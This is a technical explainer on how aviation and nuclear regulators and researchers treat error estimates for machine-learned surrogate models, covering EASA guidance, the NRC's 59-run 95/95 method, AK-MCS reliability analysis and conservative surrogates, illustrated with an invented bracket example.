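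An error estimate also needs evidence of how it was produced and tested. Tangsali and colleagues discovered only by testing on unfamiliar flows that the error bars on their airfoil predictions were far too narrow outside the training range. Records of such tests are the kind of evidence the standards call for engineers to keep.

NASA's standard requires every programme to record its acceptance criteria, including those for uncertainty, and a programme can make these as specific as it likes. For a bracket, for example, the criterion could be that the surrogate's error has a standard deviation of at most 10 MPa for designs with a predicted stress above 200 MPa, confirmed by solver runs on those designs. A surrogate with a standard deviation of 30 MPa would fail, however well its developers had documented it.

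## What aviation and nuclear regulators ask of learned models

Standards such as ASME's and NASA's bind engineers only when a contract, an employer or an authority adopts them. Aviation and nuclear regulators have more power, because they can refuse to certify an aircraft or license a reactor. Since 1988, US nuclear rules have required realistic accident calculations to include an uncertainty estimate. In aviation, requirements written specifically for learned models still existed only as guidance and drafts in late 2026.

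### What the European aviation agency asks

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper lists objectives a company should expect to meet when seeking EASA approval for a product that uses a learned model. EASA can refer to the paper in individual certification projects, but the paper is not law. It covers only models that stay fixed after approval.

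Four of its topics bear on error estimates. The bracket examples are invented.

| Topic | What EASA asks of the company | Example for the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Define the inputs for which the model is meant to work, including ranges that depend on each other | Holes of 3 to 8 mm, but only up to 5 mm in plates thinner than 4 mm |
| Generalisation error | Give a numerical bound on the gap between the error in development and the error in use | Errors above 10 MPa are at most 5 percentage points more common in use |
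| Confidence in outputs | Indicate the confidence in the output, and monitor whether it stays within a specified level | An error bar on each stress, with an alert above 10 MPa |
| Inputs outside the domain | Detect them and keep the operation safe by other means | Run the solver for a 12 mm hole |

EASA wants companies to monitor the distribution of the inputs as well as their ranges. A thin plate with a large hole can be within range on each dimension and still fall in a gap in the training data. EASA's objectives on confidence don't set a minimum coverage for error bars, so a company could meet them with bars that are too narrow unless EASA asked how the company had tested the bars.

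The concept paper's section on surrogates applies the objectives on data, training and testing in full and adds two more. The company should record the accuracy of the reference model, which for the bracket is the finite-element solver. It should also identify, document and mitigate the extra uncertainty from using a surrogate, which EASA describes as "another step away from reality".

EASA expects a surrogate to be accurate enough to match the credibility of the solver it approximates, or the company to compensate for the difference. Even a surrogate that meets this condition adds error. If the solver and the surrogate have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 MPa, the combined error has a standard deviation of about 14 MPa.

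Test data should ideally come from the real world, but a surrogate's test data may come entirely from the solver. Such a test could not reveal the 45 MPa error that the bracket's solver makes by spreading the pin load evenly, which could show up only in the record of the solver's own accuracy.

It is less clear whether a surrogate used in a design office needs an error bar on every prediction. The objectives on confidence are in a separate part of the paper, about explaining the outputs of AI-based systems, and the surrogate section doesn't explicitly extend them to surrogates. That section calls calibration important for quantifying a surrogate's uncertainty, but it sets no test or target, and its footnote on the meaning of calibration cites a company's blog post.

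### Why the generalisation bound is hard to meet

For a neural network, the bound on generalisation error may be the hardest of these objectives. EASA gives this example from statistical learning theory:

$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2N/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $G$ is the gap between the error on the training data and the error in use, $N$ is the number of training runs, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the model type is.

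Suppose the engineer counts a prediction as bad if it is off by more than 10 MPa. With $d=10$, 200 solver runs and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.45, so a surrogate with no bad predictions in training could have up to 45% bad predictions in use without violating the bound. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take about 37,000 runs, or about 35 million with $d=10{,}000$. EASA acknowledges that for neural networks such bounds are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data.

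The alternative is a bound calculated from held-out runs, which does not depend on the model's complexity. A standard formula gives a bound of 0.05 with about 600 held-out runs, and 59 are enough if none of the predictions is bad. Doing that many runs is practical for a bracket but perhaps not for a crash simulation.

Both kinds of bound assume that the designs in use come from the same population as the runs, so neither covers a design that an optimiser selected. EASA also warns that these errors are averages.

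### Models on board and surrogates in the design office

Some learned models would run in flight, for example to find the runway in camera images. The bracket surrogate is used only in the design office, so its errors can affect the aircraft only through the design or the certification report. Different texts apply to these two uses.

Aviation engineers grade on-board software from level A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, down to level E, where an error has no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept machine learning only at levels C to E. It cites its limited experience with its own guidance and the lack of established ways to meet some of the harder objectives.

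The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324) for aircraft and air-traffic systems that contain machine learning. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the draft, the first issue covers models trained on labelled examples and then fixed, up to level C. For some air-traffic software, the draft goes one level further than EASA does. It ties safety to performance thresholds and accepted errors, and it derives the performance requirements from the whole system, so the acceptable error depends on how the model is used.

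SAE's first ballot on the standard drew about 1,800 comments. SAE and EUROCAE were aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft in October, with a target date of 31 December. The standard is for systems and equipment that contain a learned model, so it would not normally apply to a surrogate that only helped to design a part.

In a discussion paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool used on the ground may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Qualification is a formal demonstration that a tool is fit for its task. If a safety-related activity relies on an unchecked output, EASA wants the company to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

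| Use of the learned model | Example | What EASA asks |
|---|---|---|
| On board | Finding the runway in camera images | The objectives of the concept paper, initially below levels A and B |
| Offline, with every relied-on output checked | A surrogate compares 4,000 brackets, and the validated solver confirms the chosen one | Possibly no qualification |
| Offline, without a full check | The surrogate's stress goes straight into the strength report | Qualification to match the risk, plus the objectives for surrogates |

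This approach suits design searches well because only the chosen bracket needs a check. If the surrogate wrongly rejects a good bracket, the company misses some savings in weight or money, but safety doesn't suffer.

Independently checking a surrogate's results with the solver works less well for failure probabilities. If an engineer computes a failure probability from a million surrogate evaluations, every evaluation contributes to the answer, so a full check would take a million solver runs. Checking a few hundred gives an estimate of the surrogate's error, but the independent check was supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

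In the United States, an older rule matters more for an offline surrogate than anything written about AI. Under section 25.307 of the airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes, manufacturers can rely on structural analysis only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise they have to run tests. The rule does not mention error bars, and even good ones would not make up for a lack of experience with a new surrogate. The solver may already have the necessary record of reliability, which is another reason to run it on the final design.

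The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap consists of principles, such as treating models that are fixed after training differently from models that keep learning. The FAA also belonged to the group that helped EASA draft its first AI proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, and it hosted the meeting at which SAE and EUROCAE presented their draft. Taking part doesn't commit the FAA to adopting either text.

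### The European rules in preparation

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act, particularly its requirements for high-risk systems. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, names the 2024 concept paper as its basis, so that paper's objectives on operating domain, generalisation and confidence may well become binding.

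The proposal is a general framework, and EASA still has to connect it to the rules for each area of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would do this in 2026. EASA was still working on the second proposal in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human supervision.

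None of those additions matters much for a bracket surrogate. In the second issue, EASA had promised that a later edition would include a table of qualification levels for surrogate software. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, shows work on AI tools separately from the rulemaking, within a phase that runs to 2027. A structural engineer will probably benefit more from the work on tools than from the rules for on-board AI.

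### How nuclear regulators came to accept realistic codes

Reactor designers have to show that the fuel would stay cool enough if a large pipe broke and the core lost its cooling water. US rules limited the peak temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel to 2,200°F (1,204°C). Nobody can run this accident on a full-size power reactor, so the evidence comes from computer codes that engineers have checked against smaller experiments.

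From the 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required pessimistic assumptions in these codes. For example, engineers had to assume 20% more heat from radioactive decay than the standard of the time gave. This approach needed no uncertainty estimate, but it left the size of the safety margin unknown and could distort the predicted course of an accident.

A best-estimate code is designed to give the most realistic result. That result may be too low about as often as it is too high, so it isn't enough by itself to show that the temperature stays below the limit. In 1988 the NRC changed its rule to allow best-estimate codes if engineers identified the uncertainties in the method and its inputs, estimated the uncertainty of the result, and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. Engineers could also keep using the pessimistic method.

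Engineers call this approach best estimate plus uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) trace it to a late-1980s procedure called CSAU (code scaling, applicability and uncertainty). "Scaling" here means extrapolating from small experiments to a full-size reactor.

The 1988 rule required "high probability" without giving a number, and NRC guidance accepted 95%. Engineers usually show this with 95% confidence. The probability means that, given the uncertain inputs, at least 95% of possible calculations would stay below the stated temperature. The confidence level has the same role as in the B-basis strength of an alloy.

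### The 59-run rule

A common way to meet the 95/95 level takes only 59 runs of the code:

1. Assign a probability distribution to each uncertain input, such as the decay heat or the size of the break.
2. Draw a random value for every input and run the code once.
3. Repeat this until there are 59 independent runs.
4. Report the highest peak temperature among them.

Let $T_{95}$ be the unknown temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below. One random run falls below $T_{95}$ with a probability of 0.95, and $n$ independent runs all do so with a probability of $0.95^n$. In that case the highest result is too low to serve as a bound. For 95% confidence, the chance of this has to be at most 5%:

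$$0.95^n\le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}=58.4$$

With 58 runs the chance is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. The derivation doesn't assume a bell curve or depend on the number of inputs, so a code with 50 uncertain inputs needs no more runs than a code with five. The same arithmetic sets an error bar from 59 held-out runs of a surrogate.

With so few runs, the result is conservative and varies considerably from one set of runs to the next. If the peak temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 950°C and a standard deviation of 80°C, $T_{95}$ is 1,082°C, but the highest of 59 runs averages about 1,135°C. An engineer who plans 93 runs instead can report the second-highest result at the same confidence, which reduces the influence of a single extreme run.

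An engineer could also fit a surrogate and evaluate it a million times, which would determine the 95th percentile of the surrogate's predictions almost exactly. But if the surrogate predicted temperatures 100°C too low for the hottest cases, the engineer would report about 982°C with hardly any sampling error and no indication of the surrogate's error. Running the code 59 times avoids this problem, although the 95% confidence still does not cover faults in the code that the engineer has left out of the input distributions.

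Wu and colleagues found that most earlier nuclear studies that used learned surrogates to quantify a simulation code's uncertainty ignored the surrogate's own error, especially when the surrogate was a neural network. Studies that used Gaussian processes were an exception.

Wu and colleagues also note that researchers often use probabilities to describe all uncertainties in these analyses, including those that come from ignorance. A 95/95 result from such an analysis averages over both real variation and what engineers don't know, so it has the same drawbacks as the bracket's averaged failure probability.

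### Kaizer's framework for learned models

Joshua Kaizer has worked on uncertainty analyses for reactor safety at the NRC since 2006 and has reviewed more than 30 of them. In the talk presenting his framework for learned models, he objected that existing frameworks rely mainly on experience and expert judgement. In that sense they are themselves "data-driven" and may miss a kind of error that nobody has seen before.

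He therefore builds his framework like a mathematical theorem, starting from axioms, or statements that must be true of any credible learned model. The reviewer asks whether the evidence reasonably demonstrates each one. The framework covers only models that predict physical values, such as stress or temperature.

Kaizer treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, in which engineers know more than the current data reveal. Reviewers would then ask the same questions about a finite-element code as about a neural network, and engineers could usually give better answers for the code. This seems a sensible way to handle borderline cases such as Crater, the formula from the Columbia investigation. Crater looked like a physics-based model, but a reviewer following Kaizer's approach would have asked what data supported it.

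The approach still requires judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as a reasonable demonstration. An axiom that the error stays small for the intended use would be very hard to demonstrate for an unfamiliar design.

An NRC engineer proposed the framework through ASME's subcommittee on machine learning, and it is not an NRC requirement. In 2025, Wu and colleagues, including Kaizer, wrote that the NRC had most of the quality aspects they discuss, such as explainability and reproducibility, "under consideration", so it had not yet adopted them as criteria.

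### The 2025 comparison of uncertainty methods

Wu and colleagues wanted error bars that contain the true value as often as stated, are no wider than necessary, and widen when a model extrapolates. They compared methods on one artificial problem and one real reactor.

The artificial data consisted of 1,000 points scattered around a known curve. The standard deviation of the scatter rose steadily from 0.1 at the left edge to 1.0 in the middle and fell back to 0.1 at the right edge, so the correct interval was ten times as wide in the middle as at the edges.

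| Method | Width of the 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Constant |
| Dropout | Nearly constant |
| Gaussian process | Constant, because the researchers assumed equal scatter everywhere |
| Bayesian network | Followed the scatter slightly |
| Conformal prediction with a second model for the size of the errors | Followed the scatter closely when both models used decision trees, less well with neural networks |
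| Ensemble | Followed the scatter closely |

With this pattern of scatter and a perfect prediction of the curve, a constant interval of about ±1.3 contains 95% of all points. But it contains almost every point near the edges and only 81% of those in the middle, where the uncertainty is greatest.

The test favours methods that learn how random scatter varies. A deterministic solver's output has no such scatter, so the ensemble's good result is weak evidence that it would work well as a surrogate for a finite-element code.

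The real data came from SAFARI-1, a research reactor in South Africa. Operators had placed copper wires along the fuel assemblies and measured how radioactive the wires became, which shows how neutrons are distributed over the height of the core. The models predicted the detector count from the control rod position and the height along the wire. Wu and colleagues tuned each type of neural network separately.

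All the methods followed the measured profiles closely. For two fuel assemblies, the 95% intervals were narrowest with the ensemble, somewhat wider with the Bayesian network and widest with dropout. Wu and colleagues conclude that the ensemble may underestimate uncertainty in regions of high variability and that dropout may overestimate it in stable regions.

They report these results as graphs and descriptions, without coverage percentages, so readers cannot tell which interval width was right. They could have checked this against the measurements, which had a statistical error of about 7%. If that is a standard deviation, a 95% interval for a new measurement has to extend at least 14% on either side of the prediction.

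The reactor test also does not show whether the error bars are reliable under extrapolation. The historical control-rod positions cover only about 100 mm of a 600 mm range, and unevenly, while a safety analysis might well need predictions for the other 500 mm. Wu and colleagues judged that gaps in the data had little effect on the operating cycle they used for testing, so that cycle was not a demanding test of the error bars.

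The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency may provide firmer evidence through an international comparison of learned models that predict when boiling stops cooling a hot surface effectively. The first phase received 47 submissions from 30 institutions, and the second is to include a major task on uncertainty.

### Law, accepted practice and expert opinion

Whether an error estimate is a precondition for using a surrogate depends on the sector and on what the surrogate replaces.

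| Sector | Law | Guidance or accepted practice | Proposal or expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US) | An uncertainty estimate for best-estimate calculations of emergency cooling, under the 1988 rule | The 95/95 level, often from 59 runs | Kaizer's framework; a separate estimate of a surrogate's error |
| Aviation | For structures on large US aircraft, a method with a reliable record, or tests | EASA's objectives on generalisation, confidence and surrogate uncertainty | EASA's draft specifications; the SAE and EUROCAE draft |

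In nuclear power, the rule on emergency cooling requires an uncertainty estimate for best-estimate calculations. It does not mention surrogates, but it covers uncertainties in the method of analysis, and a surrogate that replaces the simulation code becomes part of that method. An applicant would therefore have difficulty justifying an analysis that left out the surrogate's error. However, the NRC also accepted the older calculation, which used prescribed pessimistic assumptions and no uncertainty estimate, as a way to show that a reactor is safe.

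In aviation, EASA expects uncertainty estimates as a condition for trusting a surrogate, but the law does not require them. A manufacturer may never have to show EASA an estimate if it uses a surrogate to find a design and then proves the design with an accepted solver and tests. If it wants to use the surrogate's own results in the strength report, it should expect EASA to ask for one, though EASA has not yet set how good the estimate must be.

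## What engineers do with an error estimate and what can replace one

An engineer with a tested error estimate can accept a surrogate's prediction, widen the design margin, run the solver, or add training runs. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* points out that the actual error at a new design is unknown unless someone runs the solver, which defeats the purpose of the surrogate. With an error estimate, the engineer can run the solver only for the designs that need it.

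### A decision rule and three brackets

Suppose the bracket may fail at most once in a thousand. The margin then has to be at least 3.09 total standard deviations. One workable rule is:

1. If the design lies outside the range where the error bars have passed a test, or an optimiser picked it for its low predicted stress, run the solver.
2. Otherwise, calculate the failure probability with the surrogate's error included. If it meets the target, accept the prediction.
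3. If it misses the target, repeat the calculation with the surrogate's error set to zero. If the design still misses, change the design, because a solver run would probably not save it.
4. If only the surrogate's error makes the design miss, either widen the margin or run the solver, whichever is cheaper.
5. If many designs from one region end up at the solver, add training runs there and refit the surrogate.

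Here is the rule applied to three invented brackets. The allowable stress is 300 MPa, and variation in thickness and load again gives the stress a standard deviation of 15 MPa.

| Bracket | Predicted stress (MPa) | Error bar (MPa) | Failure probability without surrogate error | Failure probability with it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 5 mm hole | 200 | 10 | Below 0.0000001 | Below 0.0000001 | Accept |
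| B, 7 mm hole | 250 | 20 | 0.0004 | 0.023 | Widen the margin or run the solver |
| C, 12 mm hole | 180 | 12 | Below 0.0000001 | Below 0.0000001 | Run the solver |

Bracket A is clearly safe. It would meet the target even if its error bar were almost three times too narrow, so the engineer doesn't need a very good error estimate here.

Whether bracket B passes depends on the surrogate's error. The engineer can either widen the margin or run the solver, which takes twenty minutes. Widening the margin means bringing the predicted stress down to 223 MPa, which takes a plate about 12% thicker if stress falls in proportion to thickness. The bracket passes as it is if the solver returns 253.6 MPa or less, and with an error bar of 20 MPa the chance of that is about 57%. For a single bracket, the run is short enough to try first. If it took a week and the extra steel cost almost nothing, the thicker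 plate would be the better choice.

Bracket C has the lowest predicted stress and would easily pass step 2, but its hole is larger than the 3 to 8 mm holes in the training runs, so the range check has to come first. If the error bar is too narrow by a factor of 4.66, as happened with the airfoils outside their trained angles, the failure probability is about 0.019. Nobody knows the right factor for this bracket, so the engineer runs the solver. If the company expects more brackets with large holes, a batch of training runs between 8 and 14 mm will probably be better than checking each bracket separately.

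### How AK-MCS chooses its solver runs

To calculate a failure probability, an engineer has to sort perhaps a million random combinations of thickness, load and radius into safe and failed. Most are so far from the limit that a rough prediction is enough. Echard, Gayton and Lemaire built a method on this observation in 2011 and called it AK-MCS, for active Kriging and Monte Carlo simulation. An earlier method had also used error bars to choose solver runs, but it estimated the failure probability only after the last run, according to the survey *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021). AK-MCS does both together:

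1. Draw a large random population of brackets and run the solver on a few of them, for example 20.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. For every bracket in the population, it predicts the margin $\mu$ and gives an error bar $\sigma$.
3. Divide the distance to the limit state by the error bar:

$$U=\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}$$

4. Run the solver on the bracket with the smallest $U$, add the result to the training data, and refit.
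5. Stop when every bracket has a $U$ of at least 2. The failure probability is the share of the population with a predicted margin below zero.

A bracket with a predicted margin of 10 MPa and an error bar of 2 MPa has a $U$ of 5. Another with a predicted margin of 30 MPa and an error bar of 25 MPa has a $U$ of 1.2. The method runs the solver on the second bracket, although its predicted margin is three times as large, because its classification is less certain.

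If the error bars are right, a bracket with a $U$ of 2 has a $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%, chance of being on the other side of the limit. *AK-MCS-C2* describes the threshold as roughly 95% correct classification, but that figure includes errors in both directions, and only an error towards the limit can change the classification. The 2.3% is the worst case, since all other brackets have a larger $U$.

The standard test is the four-branch problem, a formula with two inputs and four separate ways to fail. Each "solver run" is one evaluation of the formula. The conformal version replaces the Gaussian process's error bars with cautious conformal intervals. *AK-MCS-C2* reports the following medians over 50 repetitions, including the 20 initial runs.

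| Test problem | True failure probability | AK-MCS: solver runs | AK-MCS: error | Conformal version: solver runs | Conformal version: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-branch, easier setting | 0.0045 | 59 | −0.2% | 66 | +0.9% |
| Four-branch, harder setting | 0.0022 | 47 | −8.1% | 53 | −5.8% |
| Oscillator with six inputs | 0.039 | 118 | −1.7% | 105 | −1.5% |
| Rastrigin function | 0.073 | 409 | −25.7% | 541 | −0.3% |

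Direct sampling would have taken 10,000 solver runs for each population, so the method avoids many solver runs. But a population of 10,000 is small for such rare failures. In the harder four-branch setting, it contains only about 22 failures, and that small number alone makes the estimate vary by about 21% from one population to the next.

On the Rastrigin function, which has many separate failure regions, AK-MCS stopped while still missing a quarter of the failure probability. The error bars had shrunk around the regions it had found, so $U$ rose above 2 in regions it had never sampled. The conformal version continued because its intervals stayed wide in those regions. But a method that picks its own solver runs breaks the exchangeability that the conformal guarantee requires. An engineer could check the coverage only with extra held-out runs, which take a long time when the solver is slow.

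Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, found the same weakness on a wider set of problems. The stopping rule was an estimated error of 2% or less in the failure probability, based on the surrogate. In 198 runs, the surrogate's probability for at least one failure mode was badly wrong, and all 198 underestimated the total failure probability. Seventeen of them met the stopping rule, with estimates between 38% and 89% of the true value. The other 181 ran out of budget first, which at least gives the engineer a reason to doubt the result.

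Yeh's main experiment compared ways of choosing the next solver run. Picking it from the random population, as AK-MCS does, generally worked at least as well as a continuous search with an optimiser. One common optimiser left a failure mode unlearned in 59 of 60 trials when it chose one point at a time. On a problem with four failure modes, population selection with four points per round needed a median of 193 solver runs to meet the stopping rule with 20 inputs and 677 with 100, though only two inputs affected the result. Population selection still produced 13 of the 17 accepted underestimates.

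Yeh therefore recommends checking that the solver runs have reached every failure region. For the bracket, an engineer could list the ways it might fail, such as yielding beside the hole or tearing at a bolt, and start with a few solver runs near each. This only helps with failures that somebody has thought of.

### A structural design tool

*Uncertainty-Aware Surrogates for Early Stage Design Prototyping* (Luxton, Weerasinghe and Kannan, 2023) describes how three engineers at the consultancy Arup showed designers error bars. They used finite-element software to calculate the first six natural frequencies of 1,978 steel building frames. Six numbers describe each frame: the number of bays in each direction and the lengths of the members. The engineers trained neural networks on 929 frames and tested them on 863 from outside the training range.

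As the designer moves sliders, the tool draws the frame and colours it from green for a narrow interval to red for a wide one. The designer can then accept the prediction or run the full analysis. Each prediction combines 150 passes and takes 36 to 39 milliseconds, which is 100 to 35,000 times faster than the finite-element software. The study compared dropout with a method that adds noise to the weights during training and saves 150 copies of the network. Both gave wider intervals for frames outside the training range, and the intervals tended to widen as the errors grew, with dropout's widening faster.

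Luxton and colleagues did not report how many of the intervals contained the correct frequency, so a designer cannot tell what a green frame guarantees. The colour also depends on the interval's width relative to the prediction, not on the design limit. If a floor needs a frequency of at least 4 Hz, a frame with an interval of 10 to 14 Hz clearly passes, but it would look redder than one with an interval of 3.9 to 4.3 Hz, which may fail. Colouring frames by the probability of missing the limit would fix this. Outside building design, *Reliable and Trustworthy Surrogate Models* (Penk, 2025), a talk about surrogates at the parts manufacturer Schaeffler, also lists clearly communicated uncertainty as a requirement.

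### 12,000 simulated flights

Aircraft fuel tanks can contain explosive vapour, so some aircraft pump nitrogen-enriched air into them to lower the oxygen level. To certify such a system, the manufacturer simulates more than 10,000 flights and works out how much of the time the tanks are flammable. In *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues at Ghent University and Boeing trained neural networks on three-quarters of 12,000 simulated flights and tested them on the rest. The networks predicted ten temperatures and nine oxygen levels throughout each flight.

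A minute counts as flammable if a tank temperature is in the dangerous range and an oxygen level is above its limit. The ensemble found 98.6% of the flammable minutes, and 97.5% of the minutes it flagged were flammable. Missed minutes and false alarms partly cancel in the total, so based on these percentages the ensemble would overstate the number of flammable minutes by about 1%, which is on the safe side. An engineer who wants more caution can widen the temperature range or lower the oxygen limit, but this will cause more false alarms.

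Heidari and colleagues judged the ensemble's error bars the most reliable, though occasionally too narrow. Intervals from networks trained to predict the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles directly were wider, and dropout's coverage was inconsistent. The ensemble's predictions stopped improving after a few networks, but its coverage kept rising until there were about 23, so a team that chose the number of networks by prediction accuracy alone would get error bars that are too narrow.

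Maintenance flights start with unusual oxygen levels. When the researchers left them out of the training data, the ensemble's error bars were clearly larger on those flights, so the ensemble could have flagged them for a full simulation. This result is better than the one on the cars, where removing the most uncertain cases lowered the error only modestly. Detecting maintenance flights may be an easier task, though, because the starting oxygen level is an input and already identifies them.

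### Confirming the final design with the solver

The simplest substitute for an error estimate is to run the solver on every design the company intends to build. A single run removes the surrogate's error for that design, including the bias from picking the best-looking candidate, and requires no assumption about the training data. For one part chosen from thousands, this is probably stronger evidence than any error bar. The solver's own errors remain, such as the one from the pin load.

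Confirming designs with the solver catches bad ones that passed the surrogate screening, but does not recover good ones that were screened out. Suppose the engineer sends a design to the solver only if its predicted stress is at most 250 MPa. With a surrogate error of 20 MPa, a design whose true solver stress is 240 MPa has a 31% chance of a prediction above 250 MPa, in which case it is discarded without being checked. Raising the cut-off to 280 MPa reduces that chance to 2.3% but sends more designs to the solver. The engineer therefore needs an error estimate to set the cut-off, even though the solver checks every design that passes.

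Engineers can instead run the solver on 59 randomly chosen rejected designs, which takes little computation. If none of the 59 is good, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the rejected designs are good. Losing a good design rarely affects safety, so many companies may reasonably skip this check.

Engineers cannot confirm a surrogate's prediction when it is needed in real time. For example, when an aircraft is about to land, there is no time to run a slow simulation of its braking.

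### Surrogates that err on the safe side

Airbus has worked on this landing problem, where a small neural network would replace the approved model of braking distance because that model needs too much memory and computing time to run on board. Overestimating the distance may give the crew an unnecessary warning, but underestimating it may result in the aircraft running off the runway. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* therefore defines a safe surrogate as one that overestimates the approved model's output with high probability.

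In *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022), networks trained in the usual way were accurate but underestimated braking distance in 53% to 55% of test cases. The remedy is to find the largest underestimate on 181,000 separate calibration cases and add that amount to every prediction. This guarantees that at most 0.04% of cases are underestimates, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the guarantee is wrong.

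This is the same idea as setting an error bar from the largest of 59 held-out errors, with far more data. For $n$ cases and a risk $\delta$ of being wrong, the share of underestimates is at most about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}=\frac{20.7}{181{,}000}\approx 0.011\%$$

The published figure is higher because it comes from a more general inequality that covers every possible shift at once.

The guarantee holds only on average over the landings in the sample. If icy runways made up one landing in 10,000, the network could underestimate every one of those landings and still satisfy the guarantee. Ducoffe notes that the choice of input distribution matters and that certification authorities require a wider range than normal operation. The guarantee also does not cover the approved model's own errors.

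Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, go further and prove that a network never underestimates. They assume that the output never falls when an input rises. For the bracket, peak stress would rise with load and hole radius and fall with thickness, so the engineer would use thickness with a minus sign. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the input range into boxes, and run the solver at the worst corner of each one, which has the highest load, the largest hole and the thinnest plate.
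2. Train a network that can only rise with its inputs, which non-negative weights ensure.
3. Check that at the best corner of each box the network predicts at least the solver's value for the worst corner.

If the solver gives 260 MPa at the worst corner of a box, the network predicts at least 260 MPa everywhere in the box, and the true solver value is never higher than 260 MPa there. The proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones, but it fails if the output does not rise steadily, and many engineering quantities do not. A vibrating part, for example, responds most strongly near its natural frequency and less on either side. Halving the box size also multiplies the number of boxes by 8 with three inputs and by 64 with six, although an adaptive version uses small boxes only where the output changes fast.

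Both methods greatly reduce accuracy. The typical errors below are root-mean-square values, and the sources do not include their units. The second quantity is an unnamed aircraft output with six inputs.

| Quantity and surrogate | Underestimates | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance, ordinary networks | 53% to 55% of tests | 2.3 to 2.4 |
| Braking distance, shifted networks | At most 0.001% of tests; 0.04% guaranteed | 9.7 to 11.9 |
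| Aircraft output, ordinary network | 35% of tests | 3.3 |
| Aircraft output, network trained on values raised by 300 | None in tests, but no proof | 303 |
| Aircraft output, proved overestimate | None possible if the assumption holds | 309 |

The proof added much less error than raising every value by 300, but a much smaller increase might also have passed the tests. Gauffriau and colleagues call the result acceptable for their application, where the aircraft takes a certain action less often. A bracket surrogate with a proportionate loss of accuracy would reject nearly every design. Conservative estimates of failure probabilities can be just as wasteful. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024) lists toy problems in which methods based on a steadily rising output estimated a true probability of 0.001 as 0.012, and one of 0.0001 as 0.0002.

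If the inputs take only a limited number of values, the developer can check them all. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines this approach for a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. The developers compare the network with the reference at every point of a discrete grid and store the correct answers wherever the network is wrong. They need no error bar because they know every error on the grid. A bracket's thickness, load and radius vary continuously, so this approach would leave the values between grid points unchecked.

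Some formal checks establish less than an engineer might assume. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda et al., 2024) examines whether small changes in the inputs cause large changes in a surrogate's output. Stability is worth checking, but it does not imply accuracy, since a surrogate that returned 200 MPa for every bracket would be perfectly stable.

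### Error bounds from the equations

An engineer can calculate a mathematical error bound by substituting the surrogate's answer into the equations it is supposed to solve. For example, if the surrogate predicts a displacement of 4.8 mm for a spring with a stiffness of 200 N/mm under a load of 1,000 N, the spring force would be 960 N, leaving 40 N of the load unbalanced. Dividing 40 N by the stiffness gives an error of 0.2 mm, without solving for the correct displacement of 5 mm.

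For a real structure, a leftover force of 40 N gives only an upper bound on the error. If the structure also has a soft direction with a stiffness of 2 N/mm, the same force in that direction would mean an error of 20 mm. A bound based only on the size of the force must cover this worst case, so it may be a hundred times too high.

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) derives a bound of this type for elastic structures:

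$$\text{error}\le C_1\,\lVert \text{force imbalance}\rVert + C_2\,\lVert \text{mismatch at the boundary}\rVert$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the part's shape and material. In *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025) make bounds practical for complicated shapes by embedding each shape in a simpler one, and they give both upper and lower bounds. The certificate in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) needs only the surrogate's output, so a buyer could check a commercial surrogate without access to its weights.

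These bounds have two advantages over statistical error bars. They do not depend on the training data, so they apply to the particular design, however unusual. They also measure the distance to the exact solution of the equations rather than to the solver's result, so such a bound could have exposed the coarse mesh in the Sleipner analysis.

But the surrogate has to predict the whole displacement field, because a single stress value such as 250 MPa can't be substituted into the equations. The elastic bound also limits only the error in strain averaged over the part, while the bracket's safety depends on the peak beside the hole. Reduced-basis models, an older family of surrogates, can come with bounds on the output itself. No bound covers the error from equations that describe the wrong problem, such as equations that assume the pin load is evenly spread when it isn't.

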